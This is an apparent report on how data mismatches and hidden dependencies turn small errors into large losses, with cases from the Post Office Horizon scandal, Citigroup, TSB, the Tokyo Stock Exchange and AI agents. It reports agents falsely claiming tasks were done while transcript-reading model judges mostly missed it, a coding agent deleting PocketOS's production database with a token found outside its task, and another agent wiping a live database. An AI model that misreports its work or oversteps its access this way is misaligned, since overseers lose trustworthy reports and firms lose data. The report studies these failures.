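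More capable models also did better, but not well enough to rely on. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27.2% of those with the partial-data fault. The true rates for partial data are probably higher, because the fault had nothing to remove or alter in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

Supervision by a stronger model reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the agents received partial data. The supervisor intervened only after an error had appeared, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never intervened. Comparing an answer with the tool's output does not expose this fault either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

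### When the agent's own report is wrong

Agents also create records. If an agent marks a refund as complete, an employee or another program may close the case without checking the payment system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) calls it "false success" when an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In the paper's opening example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

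Advani analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test, by models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36% of failures and 6% of all runs), the agent's last message claimed success. That share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

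The labels depend on the wording of the last message and on whether the database ended up as the task required. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. In some false successes, the agent may have done what it claimed but made a mistake elsewhere in the task.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal is unlikely to accept that the agent has fixed it. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only setting where the customer could check and may have differed in other ways.

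A second data set does not depend on wording, because agents in AppWorld write "success" or "fail" to a supervisor's database after carrying out personal tasks such as payments and shopping. A false "success" is therefore a corrupt record in the format the next system expects. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This is not a general rate, because Advani excluded runs that stopped without a status and two agent designs that always wrote "success" on finishing. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also old.

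Firms often have a second model review an agent's work, but reviewers that see only the transcript face the same problem. Advani tested five models as judges of the tau2-bench runs. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and access to the full task requirements did not help. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

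A simple classifier based on word patterns did better, ranking such pairs correctly about 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen. The paper reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that false successes were about 7% of the classifier's cases but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge limited to flagging 10% of runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

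### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, people lost money and reputations because the Post Office, a state-owned company, trusted wrong records over the people who disputed them. In 2000 it introduced the Horizon computer system, operated by Fujitsu, across its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, used Horizon to record transactions from stamp sales to benefit payments. Every four or five weeks, the cash and stock in the branch had to match Horizon's figures, and the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for any shortfall. Hundreds of sub-postmasters faced false accusations of theft and fraud because of faults in Horizon, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*.

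The main technical findings come from a case that sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), found a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls of the kind the sub-postmasters described, in both the original version and the online version that replaced it in 2010. He did not decide what had caused any individual claimant's shortfall. Experts for both sides agreed that the version in use by 2019 was relatively robust.

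Some errors in branch accounts came from Horizon's own software. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 numbered problems, at least five of which did not affect branch accounts. The effects of one problem lasted from 2000 to 2010. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies.

Other errors arose at the boundary between Horizon and outside systems. Lottery terminals ran on a separate system belonging to the operator, Camelot, and for years no electronic link carried their sales into Horizon. When the two sets of figures disagreed, the Post Office issued corrections to the branches' accounts. These corrections came to about £22.8 million in 2007 and £11.3 million in 2010. They fell to £4.5 million in 2011, and to under £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic feed. A Post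 Office document described the feed as a way to avoid "non compliance issues". Fraser concluded that the feed made up for a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless sub-postmasters.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions without a sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. They could do this through powerful access roles, one of which they used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Before July 2015 the logs recorded only when these users logged on and off, and before 2009 there were no such logs. As a result, nobody can establish how many branch records they altered.

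Sub-postmasters had little chance of tracing an error. Horizon did not alert them to bugs, and its transaction logs were available for only 42 days, later 60. They could print the logs on a till roll, but a day's transactions at a busy branch made a very long strip of paper. Only Fujitsu's audit data recorded which keys someone had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which charged for requests above an annual allowance, so the Post Office often relied instead on a management system called Credence.

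A dispute at the Lepton branch showed that Credence could be wrong. In October 2012 a customer there paid a £76.09 phone bill, and Credence recorded that the sub-postmaster then reversed the payment. The Post Office billed him for the money. He paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data, which showed that the sub-postmaster was right. Fraser observed that if he had paid without disputing the bill, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed and the error would have gone undiscovered. An AI agent with access only to Credence would have had no better grounds to doubt the entry.

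Sub-postmasters could not record a dispute in Horizon, and its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. They could phone a helpline, but to open for the next trading period they had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures. They had to cover a shortfall of less than £150 with their own money, and for a larger one they could pay at once or ask for time to pay. The Post Office argued that a completed statement had the legal force of an agreed account, but Fraser rejected this in an earlier judgment. A sub-postmaster who had to accept a figure had not confirmed that it was correct.

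The Post Office's corrections could also be wrong. From 2006, its staff issued more than 100,000 a year because branch data did not match data from clients such as banks. The Post Office's own figures showed that 23% of one set of disputed corrections, involving the bank Santander, had been mistakes. It had no complete figures for other corrections.

The Post Office assumed that Horizon was right, so it treated an unexplained shortfall as evidence against the sub-postmaster. Mr Latif, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that £2,000 had disappeared from Horizon when he moved it between two terminals. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Fraser accepted Mr Latif's account and compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat.

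English courts at the time also presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. For Horizon, most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's audit data and internal fault reports, which sub-postmasters could not search. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. Fujitsu sometimes closed a report with a code for user error, even when its own investigation had ruled that out. Fraser therefore rejected the bug statistics that a Fujitsu manager had compiled from these codes.

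It also discouraged the Post Office from investigating. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a report on a campaigner's claims about a Horizon error, but later that day staff received a message to stand down. That month the board approved a strategy that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose. The Post Office's lawyers, meanwhile, told the sub-postmasters that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches.

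The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that several senior people had known that the original Horizon could make errors. The inquiry found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted sub-postmasters (Payne, 2025, in The Independent). At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and ten of them attempted it. The rest of the report was still unpublished in July 2026, according to the chair's *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026).

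### Trades missing from Citigroup's reports

Horizon's errors produced shortfalls that people noticed, but at the US brokerage Citigroup Global Markets, trades were missing from reports to regulators for almost 15 years before anyone found out. The SEC's *In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.* (2016) describes the failure, and Citigroup admitted the facts.

When the SEC investigates suspicious trading, it asks brokers for records of who traded a security. Citigroup answered these requests with a program from the mid-1990s. To exclude test transactions, the program left out any with a three-digit branch code from 089 to 100. In 1998, Citigroup needed more codes as its accounts grew, and it began to use letters in them, as in 10B and 10C. The program ranked letters below the digit 0, so it treated 10B as less than 100 and left out that branch's trades. Many computers rank letters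 above digits, and on those the same filter would have kept the trades.

Eleven branch codes for real offices fell into this range between 1999 and 2008. The filter was a stale interface because it still relied on a numbering scheme that Citigroup had changed. The resulting incomplete reports were silent data corruption. The program raised no error because it was designed to remove test data and had classified the data from these offices as test data.

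The SEC could not tell that anything was missing from the reports. The reports had the right format, and each affected one lacked only about ten trades on average. Citigroup had the full trading records but no adequate process for comparing them with what it sent. Until 2013, it reviewed its reports mainly when the rules changed or a regulator asked about a particular report. It added controls in April 2013, but none detected the error.

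Citigroup's technical staff discovered the problem by chance in April 2014, while helping with an unusually large request. They noticed that one trade was missing from the results and traced the omission to the filter. They corrected the code within days. The staff responsible for the reports checked back only to 2010, although they knew the error might date from 1998. Citigroup did not tell the SEC until January 2015, and it supplied the missing data that April.

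Between May 1999 and April 2014, the error removed 34,412 trades from 3,528 reports to the SEC and other regulators. Of these, 26,810 trades, covering more than 291 million shares and options, were missing from 2,382 reports to the SEC. The SEC thought the omissions could have affected numerous investigations but did not identify any. Citigroup paid $7 million, the largest penalty for such violations at the time. Other firms had made similar errors. The SEC's *Citigroup Provided Incomplete Blue Sheet Data for 15 Years* (2016) mentions that Credit Suisse omitted more than 553,400 trades over about two years, and that a coding error at the broker Scottrade lasted more than six years.

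For every request, Citigroup now compares the number of trades that might need reporting with the number it reported. It makes this comparison daily, using numbers it already had before the check was introduced.

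## Undocumented dependencies and untested environments

Citigroup's filter had an undocumented dependency as well as a stale interface. It worked only if every branch code was a number, and the staff who began putting letters in the codes apparently did not know this. Such a dependency may be written down somewhere, perhaps in a supplier's manual or among thousands of lines of old code, but that doesn't help if the people making the change never see it.

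### How unrecorded dependencies build up

The online shop could acquire several undocumented dependencies without noticing. For example, its payment service might reject a second refund on the same order by default. Nobody at the shop chose that setting, so nobody wrote it down. If the supplier changes the default, duplicate refunds will start to go through.

The order in which programs run can matter too. The shop's fraud check might start at 1 a.m. and its refund job at 3 a.m. The refund job needs the results of the fraud check, but no program makes it wait for them. For years the check finishes in time, but it takes longer as the shop grows. One night, though nobody has changed either program, the check is still running at 3 a.m. and the shop pays refunds it should have blocked.

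Other dependencies come from side effects, which are things a program does besides its main job. The program that records a refund may also add the returned headphones to the stock count. If a developer replaces it with one that only records refunds, the stock count will be wrong even though every refund is correct.

The shop can also depend on companies that its direct suppliers use. For example, the payment service may use another firm to convert currencies. The shop has no contract with that firm and may not know it exists, but a conversion mistake still puts the wrong sum in a customer's account.

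### Why tests of each part miss them

Developers usually test a program on its own before they connect it to other systems. Testing a refund program with the real payment service would move real money, so the developer writes a stand-in that returns the replies they expect from the service. If the developer wrongly believes that the service rejects duplicate refunds, the stand-in will reject them too, and the test will pass because it contains the same mistaken assumption as the program.

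Connecting the real systems in a test can reveal the mistake, but only if the test environment (the computers, settings and data used for the test) is close enough to the live one. An exact copy of a live system is expensive, so firms often use fewer servers, invented customers and simplified connections. Testing on the live system avoids these differences but may interrupt service to real customers. Agents can also confuse the two environments, and some have deleted live data that they mistook for test data.

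### TSB's two data centres

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own banking platform, which it expected would save about £160 million a year in IT costs. The move, in April 2018, locked many customers out of their accounts. Two UK regulators fined TSB, which agreed to settle both cases. The main public sources are the regulators' explanations of the fines, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

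Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built the new platform and would run it. It relied on 85 other firms for parts of the work, although it had never managed a large group of British subcontractors. TSB had no direct contracts with these firms for this work, and in October 2017 its board heard that the bank still could not assess the risks they posed.

TSB also lacked a full description of the system it was buying. Its contract required design documents, which show what the builders intend to build and why. In 2017 TSB agreed to accept a database of what SABIS had built in place of those documents, but nobody could use it to check whether the system matched its design. The database was still incomplete in February 2018, when TSB's internal auditors stopped asking for evidence that it was accurate. Senior IT staff thought the auditors had given up too early. One wrote in an email, "I'll stay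 quiet with audit but we must still push". In March an outside adviser warned that TSB would depend more on its final tests to find problems because it had so few documents.

Those tests had to cover two data centres. TSB had chosen an "active-active" arrangement, in which both serve customers at the same time and either can take over completely if the other fails. When a customer opened the banking app, a device called a global load balancer sent the request to one data centre, which checked the customer's password and issued a security token as proof of the login. The load balancer had to send the customer's later requests to the same data centre, because the other one had no record of the session.

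The plan in the contract was to test the platform under heavy use in a separate environment, but none was available in time. TSB so planned to run the test on the live platform, which already handled its cash machines, public website and some mortgage services. At a meeting on February 28, 2018, staff considered testing only one data centre so that live services could continue on the other. They decided to test both together because that would match the conditions after the move.

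TSB later reversed this decision and accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one data centre. Testing both would have put cash machines out of service for about three or four hours. TSB also reasoned that if one data centre could handle the expected number of customers, two would handle them easily. This reasoning is sound for capacity if the data centres are identical, but a test in one cannot show whether the load balancer will divide customers correctly between two.

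TSB did check that the equipment worked as designed and that one data centre could take over from the other. It was also reassured by the services already running in both, but those were simpler than the ones it was about to launch. None of the checks reproduced the load of customers using the app and internet banking across both data centres.

TSB staff decided informally not to test the two data centres together, and left no record of the decision. They did not go back to the bank's committee for testing decisions, which could have passed the matter to senior executives. They considered the choice purely technical. They had thought about the risk of interrupting the cash machines, but not about the risk of skipping the joint test.

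### How the gap disappeared from the paperwork

TSB finished testing the day before its board met to decide on the move. That afternoon, staff circulated a 65-page test report. It disclosed that the tests had used "one data centre only", but presented this as a reason to expect better performance after launch, when the bank would have twice the capacity. A two-page summary, sent at 5:19 p.m., did not explicitly mention that the tests had used only one data centre.

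TSB's department heads relied on the summary when they signed statements that their departments were ready. These statements and a 972-page readiness memo formed part of the case for going ahead. The department heads had no reason to ask about the second data centre, because neither the report nor the summary identified a risk. The people who knew about the decision did not think it was a problem, so a longer memo would not have helped.

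Schedule pressure had also weakened TSB's other safeguards. The bank had originally worked backward from a target date of November 2017. When it became clear that TSB would miss that date, the bank announced a move in early 2018 before finishing the new plan. The new plan included a separate phase for repeating earlier tests after code changes, but TSB ran out of time, dropped the phase, and repeated only some of the tests alongside other work. On April 8 executives asked the bank's risk department to end its oversight of the project because they did not want it to distract staff or raise new issues that nobody had time to resolve.

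TSB's evidence about its suppliers was also weaker than it looked. On April 5, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready and citing written confirmations from three of its four most critical suppliers. SABIS had requested those confirmations only the day before. The fourth arrived on April 10. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the suppliers' confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" rather than reports of completed work. All but one listed outstanding tests or tasks. TSB did not ask for updated confirmations before the board's decision, or find out whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically.

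The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter, only one paragraph from the IT department, which repeated that SABIS expected to be ready and added that TSB could rely on this. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to obtain sufficient assurance from SABIS. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

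Once its data had moved, TSB would have no practical way to return to the old system if the launch failed. It could have had a different firm run a copy of Lloyds's system, but it gave up that option on April 12, when it told Lloyds it was moving to the new platform. The board had recognised the danger in December 2015, when its minutes recorded that the bank must not end up without a working IT system.

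### What happened after the launch

TSB made the move over the weekend of April 20 to 22. The data arrived safely, and TSB (2019) said that every customer account had transferred "to the penny". But after a customer logged in at one data centre, the load balancer sometimes wrongly sent the next request, such as one for a balance, to the other, and the app reported that the session had expired or was invalid. The software that issued security tokens made the problem worse because it was misconfigured. It shared tokens between the two data centres, although the design called for each to handle its own customers separately.

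In the first week, the app and internet banking were at times completely unavailable. Customers who could not log in called the bank or went to a branch, where they faced other technical faults and long queues. All 550 branches had problems. TSB did not return to normal service until December 10, 2018. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints about the move and paid £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million because it settled.

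The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the missing test would probably have revealed the configuration problem behind the outages in the app and internet banking. The other regulator said only that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of the faults. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May went further, and Tech Monitor quotes it as saying that the decision to test only one data centre made the faults "impossible to identify" before launch. TSB's board disagreed with parts of that review, but TSB had specified that the two data centres should be identical, and it named their inconsistent setup as a key cause of the disruption.

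The Financial Conduct Authority's view is plausible because the fault appeared almost as soon as large numbers of customers were using both data centres. But finding the fault would not have prevented the whole incident, because some of the trouble came from programming errors and a lack of capacity, including in the telephone system and the branches.

### Tokyo's backup that did not take over

The Tokyo Stock Exchange had tested its backup, but in conditions that differed in one small respect from those of the eventual failure. On October 1, 2020, a memory card failed in a storage device that much of the exchange's trading system relied on. An identical device should have taken over automatically within 30 seconds, but it did not, and the exchange closed for the whole day. The *Investigation Report* (2020), by independent outside directors of Japan Exchange Group, the exchange's parent company,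 traces the failed takeover to a setting called "On Panic".

The backup had two ways of detecting a failure. Each device regularly sent the other a "heartbeat" message to show that it was working, and if the messages stopped, the other device would take over 15 seconds later. A failing device could also send a "panic" message, which allowed the other to take over immediately. The On Panic setting controlled the second method. The exchange had switched it off because it understood from the manual that the slower method would still work. The device behaved differently:

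| On Panic setting | Takeover according to the manual | Actual takeover after a panic message |
|---|---|---|
| True | Immediate | Immediate |
| False (the exchange's choice) | 15 seconds after the heartbeat stops | None, if the panic message comes before the heartbeat stops |

The manual was correct when the exchange launched the first version of this trading system in 2010, and the technology company Fujitsu had tested the takeover with the setting at False. Fujitsu bought the device from another manufacturer, which the investigators call Company A, and sold it under its own name. Company A later changed what False did on newer models and made True the default. It recorded the new default in its specification but not the new behavior of False.

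Fujitsu's product manager tested the default setting on a real device but checked the other settings only against the specification. Fujitsu assumed that Company A had tested them all. Fujitsu's engineers then kept the setting at False in two later versions of the trading system because it had caused no trouble before. The exchange reviewed the design and found that it matched the manual, but by then the manual was out of date. The exchange's backup depended on a change at its supplier's supplier that nobody had told the exchange about.

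Before launching the latest version in 2019, Fujitsu and the exchange tested the takeover by cutting off the heartbeat messages. The backup took over as expected, so they concluded it would do so after any failure of the device. But the test did not include a panic message before the heartbeat stopped. At 7:04 a.m. on October 1, the failing device sent one before its heartbeat stopped, and the backup stayed inactive. The setting could have stayed wrong for years longer if the memory card had kept working.

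A second dependency made it hard to stop trading. The exchange had several ways to do this, including an emergency procedure for when the normal controls were unavailable. But all of them read files from the same storage device, so none worked. Staff instead disconnected the brokers from the trading system at 8:54, six minutes before the market opened.

The trading system itself was still running. At 9:00 it began matching the orders it had already received, and for about a minute it published the resulting trades, which the exchange then had to declare invalid. Engineers had no prepared procedure for switching to the backup by hand. After several failed attempts, they succeeded at 9:26.

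By that time the exchange could not simply reopen. Restarting the system would erase the morning's orders, which the brokers' own systems would still show as placed. If the exchange did not restart it, the brokers would receive notices of the invalid trades. After consulting brokers, the exchange judged that those able to resume that day would probably account for less than half of normal trading, and half was the minimum in its contingency plan. It was the first time a failure had stopped trading for a full day, and the exchange's chief executive stepped down at the end of November, as Umekawa (2020) reported for Reuters.

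The investigators placed most of the responsibility on Fujitsu. They thought the exchange could not reasonably have found the mistake in the manual by itself, but should have asked for a test of the kind of failure that occurred. They relied on the exchange's own account of events, so their division of blame deserves some caution. Other sources support their technical finding. The Japanese regulator's order, reproduced by Markets Media, also describes a discrepancy between the manual and the device, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020) acknowledged that it had no plan for halting trading if the storage device became unavailable.

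### When a coding agent replaces an old system

Firms have begun to use AI agents to rewrite old software, which requires finding dependencies like these and carrying them over. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested how well an agent does this on a shopping mall management system that has been in use for over two decades. The system is written in Visual Basic 6, a programming environment that Microsoft discontinued in 2008.

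The researchers chose 12 features, totaling about 36,000 lines of code, that ranged from a simple list of colors to a purchasing process with several levels of approval. Alves, who maintains the system, first went through the old code by hand and listed 331 things it did. These were 160 rules, such as refusing a duplicate code, and 171 database operations. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, then rewrote each feature in a modern language in a single session, with access to the old code but no human feedback. The researchers compared the results with the list and ran both versions to see what each one saved.

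The agent reproduced 231 of the 331 items, or 70%. It did well on the six simple features, with 68 of 75 items correct, but managed only 61 of 130 on the two most complex. The 100 failures were of five kinds:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a neighbouring module, such as data import or reports | 42 |
| It left out a database operation | 22 |
| It left out a rule | 20 |
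| It left out a connection to another module, such as an email notification | 10 |
| It wrote something incorrectly | 6 |

Neighbouring modules and connections to other modules account for 52 of the failures. In all, 94 were omissions, even though the researchers had given the agent the relevant code. Omissions are hard to catch in a review because a reviewer can spot a faulty rule by reading the new code, but has to know the old system to notice that a rule is missing.

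One omission was in the routine that saves a purchase request. In a simplified version of the old code, the routine does three things:

1. It records the request as open, or as finalised if the company has chosen to skip the approval of individual items.
2. If the company requires approval from managers, it can email the people who must approve the request, which cannot move forward until they do.
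3. It saves the items that the employee wants to buy.

The agent's version saves the request and its items, always marking the request as open. It sends no email and ignores the setting for skipping approval. An employee would see the request saved as usual, and a test that checked the database for the request and its items would pass. But the managers would not know that a purchase was waiting for their approval. Depending on how the rest of the new system treated open requests, the purchase would either wait indefinitely or go ahead without approval.

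A developer wouldn't expect from its name that a save routine also sends an email. The company's control over its spending depends on that email, even though it looks optional. This side effect was at least visible in the code, but other dependencies were less obvious. The old system refused to delete certain codes for types of consumption, such as water or energy, and one of the protected codes came from a database setting loaded each time the program started. The agent left this protection out.

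In another case, the old system checked that no two mobile devices had the same identification number. The agent wrote a correct version of this check, but the new program never used it when someone added or changed a device. The check would pass a test on its own, even though the program accepted duplicates. Of the two people who assessed the new code, Alves counted this as a failure and a second engineer counted it as correct. They agreed on 149 of the 160 rules overall.

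In the same feature, the old code checked for an existing record of a device's last synchronisation and updated it, or created one if there was none. The agent's version always created a new record, so duplicates corrupted the data without raising an error.

The agent's success depended partly on how the old code was organised. In three of the four features of medium complexity, the rules were concentrated in a few well-structured files, and the agent reproduced at least 92% of them. In the fourth, many of the rules were scattered through the code for the input forms, and the agent reproduced half. Better-organised code may therefore improve results even with the same model. But the agent could read the files containing the rules it missed, so a more careful agent might have found them. The agent may also have wrongly treated the neighbouring modules as outside its task.

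The 70% is not a general success rate. Alves and colleagues studied one system, one model and only two highly complex features. Stronger models are now available, and earlier research suggests that an agent would do better with human feedback between attempts. The agent's work on all 12 features took 59 minutes and cost $50.29, so a firm could easily afford to have it try again.

A second attempt would help most if someone could tell the agent what the first one missed. Alves could because he knew the old system and had listed its behavior before the agent started. Without such a list, the new software would appear to work, and a firm might not discover that the approval emails had stopped until someone asked why a purchase had never arrived.

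## How a small mismatch becomes a large loss

One wrong refund costs the online shop $80. If the agent repeats the mistake all weekend, the loss can be hundreds of times larger. The total depends on how fast the agent acts, what its permissions allow, how long people take to stop it and how much they can undo.

### A simple model of loss

The following model is only an illustration:

**Loss = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop) × share that cannot be reversed**

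Suppose the agent issues three wrong refunds of $80 every minute. Staff notice after 50 minutes, take another 10 to stop it, and recover half the money. The shop loses 3 × $80 × 60 × 0.5 = $7,200. A clerk who made the same mistake once every ten minutes would have cost the shop $240 over the same hour, assuming it also recovered half the money.

Five conditions make such losses larger:

| Condition | Effect in the model | In the refund |
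|---|---|---|
| A credential broader than the task | More harm per action | The agent can refund any amount, although its job never requires more than $200 |
| Actions that cannot be undone | A larger permanent share | The shop pays refunds by instant transfer and cannot recall them |
| Backups that share the fate of the original | A larger permanent share | The command that deletes the order records also deletes their backup |
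| Speed beyond human reaction | More harmful actions before anyone responds | The agent pays 500 customers while a manager reads the first complaint |
| Retries that repeat the harm | More harmful actions per minute | The harness resends a slow request, and the customer gets paid twice |

Knight Capital's router, which kept trading after its orders were full, made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. That is about 89,000 a minute, or 1,480 a second. Knight lost about $460 million, which works out at roughly $10 million a minute and $115 a trade. The $460 million is what Knight lost after recovering what it could, so the last term in the model is 1:

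89,000 trades per minute × $115 × 45 minutes × 1 ≈ $460 million

This calculation helps show that the loss came from a large number of trades that cost Knight an average of only $115 each. It cannot predict anything, because the $115 is calculated from the total loss. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up when the market opened and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the router. If the losses came at a constant rate, stopping it within five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Even someone who needed only one minute to read an alert and shut the router down would have let through 89,000 trades.

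### Why losses do not grow in a straight line

But Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. Its own buying pushed up the prices it paid, and it then had to sell what it had bought. Twice as many trades could therefore cost more than twice as much. The attempted repair also started the faulty code on seven more servers, so Knight may have lost much more per minute later than in the first five minutes.

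Other faults do most of their damage at once. An agent can delete a database in a single action, for example. The harm from the outage then depends on when it happens. A car rental firm may barely notice an outage at midnight, but on a Saturday morning it has customers waiting at the counter.

If a fault corrupts data gradually, the loss can jump when the last clean backup expires. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. A customer who uses all three and notices a fault within a few days can restore a copy from the day before the fault began. If the customer notices after a month, the nearest clean copy may be up to a month older than the fault, and after about three months no clean copy is left.

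Retries can accelerate a fault. In the earlier example, the shop's harness repeated any request that got no answer within ten seconds. If an overloaded payment service takes 35 seconds to reply, the customer gets four refunds totaling $320. The service also has four times as many requests to process, which slows it further and leads to more repeats.

An agent may also add to the harm by trying to repair it. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, but an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, and agents do sometimes stop.

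### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It was the Railway customer whose production database an AI agent deleted through an old endpoint in April 2026. Both the company's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. Each had a reason to stress the other's mistakes, but they agree on the central events.

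The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, appeared on Saturday, April 25, and dates the deletion to the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also lists April 24. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives the date as April 25.

The two accounts give this sequence:

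1. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use to test changes before they reach customers.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
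4. It sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the token and the volume's identification number. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The volume held PocketOS's live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the task. The request did not state which environment the volume belonged to. Crane's instructions also failed to prevent the deletion, although the agent's reply quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

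Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers could not restrict one. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says this token covered the whole account. Railway is better placed to know which tokens it offered, so Crane was probably wrong about this. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear and steered users toward more access than they needed.

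Crane had a stronger point about what a token could do. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list are limited in where they work, and he does not describe any that would permit changes to domains but not deletions. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete the database. Leib reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that PocketOS's agent was "granted" a token with full permissions, but according to both detailed accounts, the agent found the token.

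The sources also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the agent had deleted both, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Railway's documentation partly supports him, since it warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He adds that the old endpoint made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the dashboard. PocketOS therefore had no recent backup it could reach, but Railway still had the data.

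The claim that PocketOS lost three months of data also comes from Crane's post. When he wrote it, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover anything. He had restored the three-month-old copy, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

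The old copy had also created a new mismatch between systems. PocketOS's newest customers no longer existed in its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back, so reports of a permanent three-month loss are out of date. Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact, not counting the time before that.

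Faster detection would have made little difference, because there was only one harmful action and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The off-site copy mattered most because it reduced the permanent loss from three months of records to almost nothing. PocketOS would have recovered sooner if it had known about that copy and had a way to request it.

The 48-hour delay Railway has since added to the endpoint does not cover every way of losing data. In May, a reply to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) on Railway's help forum explained that the delay applies when a customer deletes a volume but apparently not when they wipe it. A customer can also delete tables without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described doing this by accident and asked Railway to check its disaster backups, citing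 the PocketOS recovery.

### A test database and a television season

In July 2026, another agent reportedly treated a live database as disposable. The reports are based on a Reddit post by the developer, who had given Claude Opus 5 unrestricted access to the database behind a personal website. The fullest report is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent.

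The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. To plan a change, this version of Prisma could replay earlier changes in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma emptied at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of the scratch copy's. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of instructions. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared entirely because the folder predated them. The developer lost user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

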